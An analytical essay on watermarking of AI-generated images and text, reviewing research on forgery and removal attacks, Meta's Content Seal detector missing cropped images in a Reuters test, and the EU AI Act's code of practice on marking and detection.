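In January 2025, Fernandez wrote that forging a watermark was "considerably difficult" without white-box access to the embedder or extractor. By October he had co-authored a paper on a method that does not need that access. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to copy a watermark from a single marked picture onto unrelated ones. The attacker does not need to know the watermarking method or see the detector's output, so this is a no-box attack in the thesis's terms.

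Earlier forgery methods usually needed thousands of pictures with the same hidden message, or pairs of pictures with and without the watermark. The new method uses a network trained to tell natural pictures from ones with faint artificial patterns. This training doesn't use real watermarks, which gave worse results when tried because they were less varied.

In the forged pictures, the extractor read 100% of the bits correctly for a method called CIN, 83% for MBRS and Video Seal, and 61% for TrustMark. An 83% match is more than enough for detection. MBRS hides 256 bits, and if each bit read from an unmarked picture were a fair coin flip, the chance of matching 83% of them would be below 10⁻²⁶. The false positive guarantee doesn't protect against forgery, because it covers only pictures without a watermark, and a forged picture has one.

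TrustMark held up better, possibly because its extractor's output depends on the picture as well as the hidden signal. Souček and colleagues recommend training extractors to reject a watermark taken from a different picture. They tested only post-hoc watermarks, so their experiments don't show how easily someone could forge Stable Signature by this method. But a released model makes forgery easier in another way, because if someone edits a real photograph with it, the marked decoder adds the watermark to the result.

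A forged watermark can do more harm than a removed one. Most pictures have no watermark anyway, so nobody should conclude much from its absence, whereas a forged watermark is false evidence with a very low p-value. A forger could discredit a genuine photograph of a crime by making it look AI-generated, or get an innocent user blamed by copying that user's personal message. Some news agencies and camera makers watermark authentic photographs, and a forger could copy those marks to make a fake look real. Once forgery is easy, people also have reason to doubt correct detections. Fernandez suggested in his thesis that forgery might be the more serious problem, and his later paper makes that concern much more pressing.

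### Three technical replies

Fernandez calls semantic watermarks "a highly promising research direction". They change what a picture depicts, such as the position of objects, instead of adding a faint pattern to its pixels. The best known, Tree-Ring, does this by hiding a pattern in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. He expects such watermarks to resist regeneration better, because regenerating a picture changes its pixels but usually not its content.

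Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, tested Tree-Ring and seven related watermarks against ordinary AI editing, such as swapping an object or changing the style. Tree-Ring's detection rate fell to between 63% and 80%, depending on the editor, while the others stayed at 98.6% or above. After five successive edits, the detector found Tree-Ring in only 6% of pictures but still found five of the other watermarks every time. These results are good support for the general idea, but not for Tree-Ring, its best-known example. However, the detection rates allow about one false positive in a hundred, and none of the edits was intended to remove the watermark.

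Marks of this kind bring back the original problem when a model is released, because a user can replace the marked starting noise with ordinary noise, as Hu and colleagues point out. Fernandez noted in 2025 that no semantic watermark yet worked from within the model's weights.

His second reply concerns autoregressive image models, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model builds a text. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, including Fernandez, adapted the green-list watermark to these models in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025). The main difficulty is that a detector has to recover the tokens from the finished picture and often gets them wrong. They fine-tuned the encoder and decoder so that the recovered tokens match the originals more often.

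Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, attacked this watermark and three similar ones. In most cases they could remove the mark with limited loss of quality, without the original model or the secret key. They tested the version by Jovanović and colleagues without the extra layer that protects it against rotation and similar changes, but their main attacks did not rely on such changes. They also forged marks from a single picture. For one of the other methods, BitMark, a forged pattern lowered a real photograph's p-value from 0.02 to 10⁻¹⁹. The watermark of Jovanović and colleagues also depends on how the program picks tokens, so anyone with a copy of a released model can pick them without the watermark.

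DistSeal is the only one of the three built for released models. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, including Fernandez, describe it in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026). They first train an embedder that marks latents instead of pixels, then fine-tune either the decoder or the generator to reproduce the marked results. DistSeal keeps the embedder as a teacher for this second step, whereas Stable Signature discards its embedder beforehand. In a direct comparison on pictures that had been compressed, cropped and darkened, DistSeal's decoder version kept 91% of the bits and Stable Signature's training method kept at most 78%.

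A mark in the decoder, like Stable Signature's, survives any change to the generator but disappears if someone swaps in another decoder. Putting the mark in the generator avoids this problem, but fine-tuning the generator weakens the mark. Rebuffi and colleagues simulated a user who adapts a diffusion model with 50 unmarked pictures. The share of correct bits fell from over 99% to 82% with gentle training and to 70% with more aggressive training. At 70% of 64 bits, roughly one unmarked picture in 1,200 would match as well by chance, too many false matches for the mark to be of use in screening a large platform.

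None of these methods withstands an owner who can retrain the weights and wants to remove the mark. The mark from DistSeal's generator version can fade even when the owner only wants to adapt the model. In-model watermarking still changes who can avoid the mark. Anyone who could edit a text file could turn off the watermark in Stable Diffusion's original code, whereas avoiding Stable Signature's requires a graphics processor and some skill, or a cleaned copy of the model from someone who has both.

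Those copies mostly spread through a few sites, and Fernandez asks whether platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face should enforce in-model watermarking or whether whoever uploads a model is responsible. He leaves the answer to regulators. A host could generate some samples from each uploaded model and reject the model if they lack a watermark, but it would need access to every developer's detector. For language models, it would also reject many honest uploads, since the results of Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that routine quantization or fine-tuning can remove the watermark.

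## Detection on large platforms: the 2026 talk and Meta's Content Seal

Fernandez's CVPR talk is about how a company can take a watermark that works in the laboratory and use it on billions of pictures. He concludes that generation-time watermarking is more secure against deliberate removal, while post-hoc watermarking is "much much more flexible". He says companies almost always use post-hoc methods for that flexibility, except for text.

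The security advantage of semantic watermarks comes from their freedom to change more of the image. A post-hoc embedder must keep the picture looking the same. In one of Fernandez's examples, Pixel Seal hides 256 bits at about 48 dB, so a pixel typically changes by only one brightness level out of 255. An attacker may need only a similarly small change to erase the pattern. A semantic watermark is added during generation, when there is no original picture to preserve, so it can alter the scene itself. Fernandez showed that a watermark for autoregressive image models survived two regeneration attacks that often defeat the best post-hoc methods, although Müller and colleagues removed that watermark by other means.

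Adding the mark during generation does not guarantee this advantage. Stable Signature is a generation-time method, but it also leaves a faint pattern in the pixels, and attackers have removed it. Fernandez (2025) had already written in *A Taxonomy of Watermarking Methods for AI-Generated Content* that "no single method is universally superior".

### Why companies pick the less secure kind

Fernandez explains the industry's choice by imagining that Meta adopts Tree-Ring, the semantic watermark that hides a pattern in a diffusion model's starting noise. To check a picture, the detector must recover that noise by running the diffusion process backwards. He estimates that this takes about 10 seconds per picture and calls it impossible to scale to Facebook and Instagram. At that rate, checking a billion pictures a day would require roughly 116,000 processors running continuously, if each handled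 one picture at a time. A post-hoc extractor reads the bits in a single pass through a network. If that took ten milliseconds, about 116 processors would be enough.

Running the process backwards also requires the generator. When Meta replaces its generator, pictures from the old one keep circulating, so the platform has to test every upload against both models. This doubles the compute needed for detection, and a third model would triple it.

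Meta also has devices that take photographs, and it may want to mark those photographs as real. A camera has no generator to modify, so the company would have to build a post-hoc system anyway, and could then use it for AI images too.

The last obstacle is getting the people who build generators to cooperate. A generation-time watermark requires a change to the model or the way it samples, and Fernandez says these developers "do not like when you touch the sampling". DistSeal removes some of the other drawbacks. It uses an ordinary extractor, so detection does not take ten seconds, and Rebuffi and colleagues report that marking latents is 20 times faster than marking pixels. But someone still has to fine-tune the model at the end of its development to build the watermark into it.

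Text is probably the exception because these drawbacks are much smaller there. A post-hoc method would have to reword finished sentences, whereas a model can favor certain words as it writes. The detector then needs only the text, the key and at most a small auxiliary model, so it doesn't have to run the large model again.

The Tree-Ring example includes only the company's costs, but when someone removes a watermark to deceive people, most of the harm falls on others. A company that counts only its own costs would therefore choose post-hoc marking even if it were far less secure. Fernandez can defend the choice by arguing that most casual users will never run a regeneration attack.

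To make post-hoc systems even more flexible, he asks whether a company could train a small embedder for cameras and a larger one for AI images to work with a single extractor, and whether it could later improve the embedders without replacing that extractor. Stable Signature suggests that this is feasible, since its training keeps the extractor fixed and adapts the decoder to it. Keeping one extractor would save a lot of engineering and keep old pictures detectable. However, if it leaked, it would help attackers remove or forge the marks on both real and generated pictures, and the company couldn't replace it without losing the ability to detect everything it had already marked.

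### Who runs the detector

In his thesis, Fernandez describes a dilemma over who should be able to run a detector. If a company publishes its extractor, it enables white-box attacks. If it lets the public query the detector only through an interface, attackers can submit a picture, alter it slightly and try again until the result changes. If it keeps the detector private, the model's owner is "both judge and jury", and outsiders have to take its word about what its own generator made. Fernandez would prefer trusted, unbiased bodies to handle watermarking and detection, but he does not specify who they would be or who would govern them.

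Neural watermarks violate Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. An attacker who knows a neural watermark's extractor can attack the watermark without knowing anything else.

Fernandez suggests two solutions, both from cryptography. In asymmetric watermarking, only the holder of a private key can add the mark, but anyone can check for it without the key. In zero-knowledge detection, the owner proves to an outsider that a picture contains the mark without revealing anything that would help remove it. He says neither is widely used because the methods require too much computation and are "very mathy", and some are dated.

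Neither asymmetric watermarking nor zero-knowledge proofs would solve the whole problem, even if they were efficient. Asymmetric watermarking seems better suited to stopping forgery than removal, because someone who can run the detector without limit can keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A zero-knowledge proof would stop an owner from falsely claiming a detection, but the owner could still refuse to prove an embarrassing one. Fernandez describes the ultimate goal as a watermark that anyone can detect and only authorized parties can embed, which does not cover resistance to removal.

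In the 2026 talk, Fernandez was still asking how best to protect a public interface and whether an open-source extractor is "even possible". Companies face the same problem because they would have to share detectors to find each other's content on their platforms, and each shared extractor could leak.

### Content Seal

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). Every picture the generator makes carries an invisible watermark called Content Seal, and Meta opened a preview of a public detector at the same time. Yildirim (2026) reported in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds* that Meta said the watermark would survive when people "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture.

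Reuters tested the detector within days, as Vyas and Davis (2026) describe in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*. The agency made 40 pictures with Muse Image, and the detector recognised all of them. Reuters then cropped the same pictures to between about a third and a half of their original size, and the detector missed 22 (55%). With so small a sample, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

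Meta replied that the tool was a preview. It said the watermark should survive common edits, but heavy cropping may destroy the signal. However, cropping to a third of the picture is fairly common. For example, trimming a widescreen image to fill a vertical phone screen keeps only 32% of it.

Research watermarks have survived harsher crops, such as the 10% crops on which Fernandez and his co-authors tested Stable Signature in 2023. Reuters does not specify whether "size" means area or side length, but even if it means side length, the smallest crops kept about 11% of the area, slightly more than in the 2023 test.

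Content Seal may use a fainter mark than Stable Signature, whose pictures measured only about 30 dB. A fainter mark leaves less evidence in each part of the picture. Meta may also have set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms. Vyas and Davis don't report the mark's strength, the threshold or any test on unmarked pictures, so the cause remains unknown.

The failure also can't simply be attributed to Fernandez. According to his website, he developed the watermark for Imagine, an earlier Meta image generator. But Vyas and Davis do not say who designed Content Seal or connect it with Pixel Seal, the research watermark that Souček, Fernandez and colleagues present in *Pixel Seal* as practical for real-world use.

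Still, the test is evidence against his 2024 view that robustness "is not truly problematic". Cropping is ordinary processing, and by 2023 researchers had built a mark that could survive it, yet the one in Meta's preview often did not. The reason may be a tradeoff he described in his 2026 talk, that a production team has to balance robustness against speed, invisibility and easy updates. If so, robustness is still a problem for the company that deploys the watermark.

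The result also weakens his argument about deterrence, which assumes that removal is complicated and deliberate. A person who crops a picture to fit a screen has done nothing complicated and may not know it had a watermark, and someone who crops it to deceive people can claim the same ignorance.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement over catching none. The detector caught 45% of the cropped pictures, which is still useful against someone who posts in bulk. If misses were independent, an account that posted ten such pictures would have a 99.7% chance of having at least one flagged. Someone who posted only one would evade detection 55% of the time.

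Outsiders could discover the weakness only because Meta had opened its detector to the public. In his dilemma, Fernandez treats public access mainly as a security risk, but that access also lets journalists check a company's claims. So far, journalists and researchers have tested Meta's tool less than older ones, according to the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters.

### What a platform should do with a detection

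The obvious use of a detector is to label AI content. In his thesis, Fernandez warns of a "rebound effect", in which labels make people more willing to believe unlabelled content. That content would include fakes the detector missed, pictures from unknown models, and authentic pictures shown in a false context.

The risk depends on how much a detector catches. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated, and a detector labels 45% of them and no real pictures. Of the 910 unlabelled pictures, 110 are AI-generated, so a viewer who takes a missing label as proof that a picture is real will be wrong about 12% of the time. With 90% detection, only 2.4% of the unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated, but that 2.4% would probably include many of the fakes that people had worked hardest to hide.

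Fernandez offers no experimental evidence that people react this way. In *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, Ziv (2026) raises the related worry that these tools will create false confidence in content marked as genuine.

Fernandez also mentions that a platform can combine evidence from everything an account posts instead of judging each item alone. Ten pictures that each have a p-value of 0.01 are weak evidence individually, but if they are independent, a standard method of combining the p-values gives about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. But pictures from one account often resemble each other, and the extractor may make the same mistake on all of them, so the combined p-value can be far too small. A platform would need to calibrate the test on whole accounts.

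A watermark doesn't help if nobody checks for it. Fernandez gives the example of Suno, which generates music with AI and watermarks its songs. He wrote in January 2025 that no platform, including Facebook, YouTube and Spotify, checked for the watermark. He blamed regulations that push each company to develop its own method quickly, so that "nobody is responsible for detection".

### The European rules

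Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code, which is voluntary. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have signed the part on marking and detection (European Commission, 2026).

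The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) largely matches Fernandez's view of which methods work. Signatories must generally add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to images, audio and video. Fingerprinting is optional and is not enough on its own, and the drafters judged forensic detection too immature to meet the legal standard.

But the law also requires robustness, along with effectiveness, reliability and interoperability, "as far as this is technically feasible". That qualification may not excuse a watermark that disappears when someone crops a picture to a third, since Stable Signature survived heavier cropping in 2023. The law also takes into account the state of the art and the limits of each type of content, so a company could reply that a stronger watermark would spoil its pictures.

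For text, the code requires a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, show why texts of about that length can be too short. Suppose an editor replaces each token at random with probability δ, and each token's watermark signal also depends on the h tokens before it. The share of the signal that survives is

(1 − δ)ʰ⁺¹

With h = 4 and one token in ten replaced, 59% of the watermark signal survives. Because the detector cannot identify which parts survived, the length of text it needs grows with the inverse square of that share, to nearly three times what it would need without the replacements. They propose that detectors be allowed to answer "inconclusive", with separate limits on how often they wrongly attribute unmarked text and how often they wrongly rule out marked text.

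The code favors open access to detectors. Signatories must offer a free detector to anyone who may encounter their content, though they may restrict the one for text watermarks to verified experts. They can publish a specification, release software or run an online service. Publishing a specification or releasing software could give attackers the white-box access Fernandez warns about, and an online service gives them a detector to query.

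The code also limits how a company can defend an online detector. The company can't cap requests from journalists, researchers and civil society groups. By comparing submissions, it could notice someone probing the detector with many versions of one picture, but it has to delete each picture immediately after checking it. It may keep minimal data for security, such as traffic logs, and perhaps that will be enough to spot probing. Signatories must also provide signed copies of detection results on request. These would help prove what a detector reported, but the company would still control the detection.

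Under a further rule, a company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one still recognises previously marked content. With Tree-Ring, that could mean keeping every old generator running indefinitely, which strengthens the commercial case for post-hoc marking. The code encourages model providers to build watermarking into their models but does not require it.

Signatories also have to make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, quotes two ways to do this, either a shared standard that routes each query to the right detector or a publicly readable signpost in the content that identifies the detector to use. At present, someone checking a picture has to try each company's system in turn.

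This provides more limited interoperability than a common watermark, but it is safer because companies can direct queries to each other without handing over their extractors. It could also reduce false alarms, since a platform with a reliable signpost would usually need to run only one detector on each picture. If it ran 50 detectors, each with a false positive rate of one in a million, it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 20,000, or 50,000 for every billion uploads.

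The signpost has the weakness that Fernandez identified in public detectors, because anything everyone can read is easier to remove. If it is stored in the metadata, a screenshot will probably remove it. Losing the signpost does less harm than losing the watermark, because the platform can still try every detector.

The code does much less about the problem Fernandez illustrated with Suno. Article 50(2) puts the marking duty on companies that provide generators. The code encourages platforms to preserve metadata, and it encourages signatories to work with others on building detectors into platforms, but both steps are optional. After February, a music service that chooses to check for a Suno-style watermark should be able to find the right detector much more easily.
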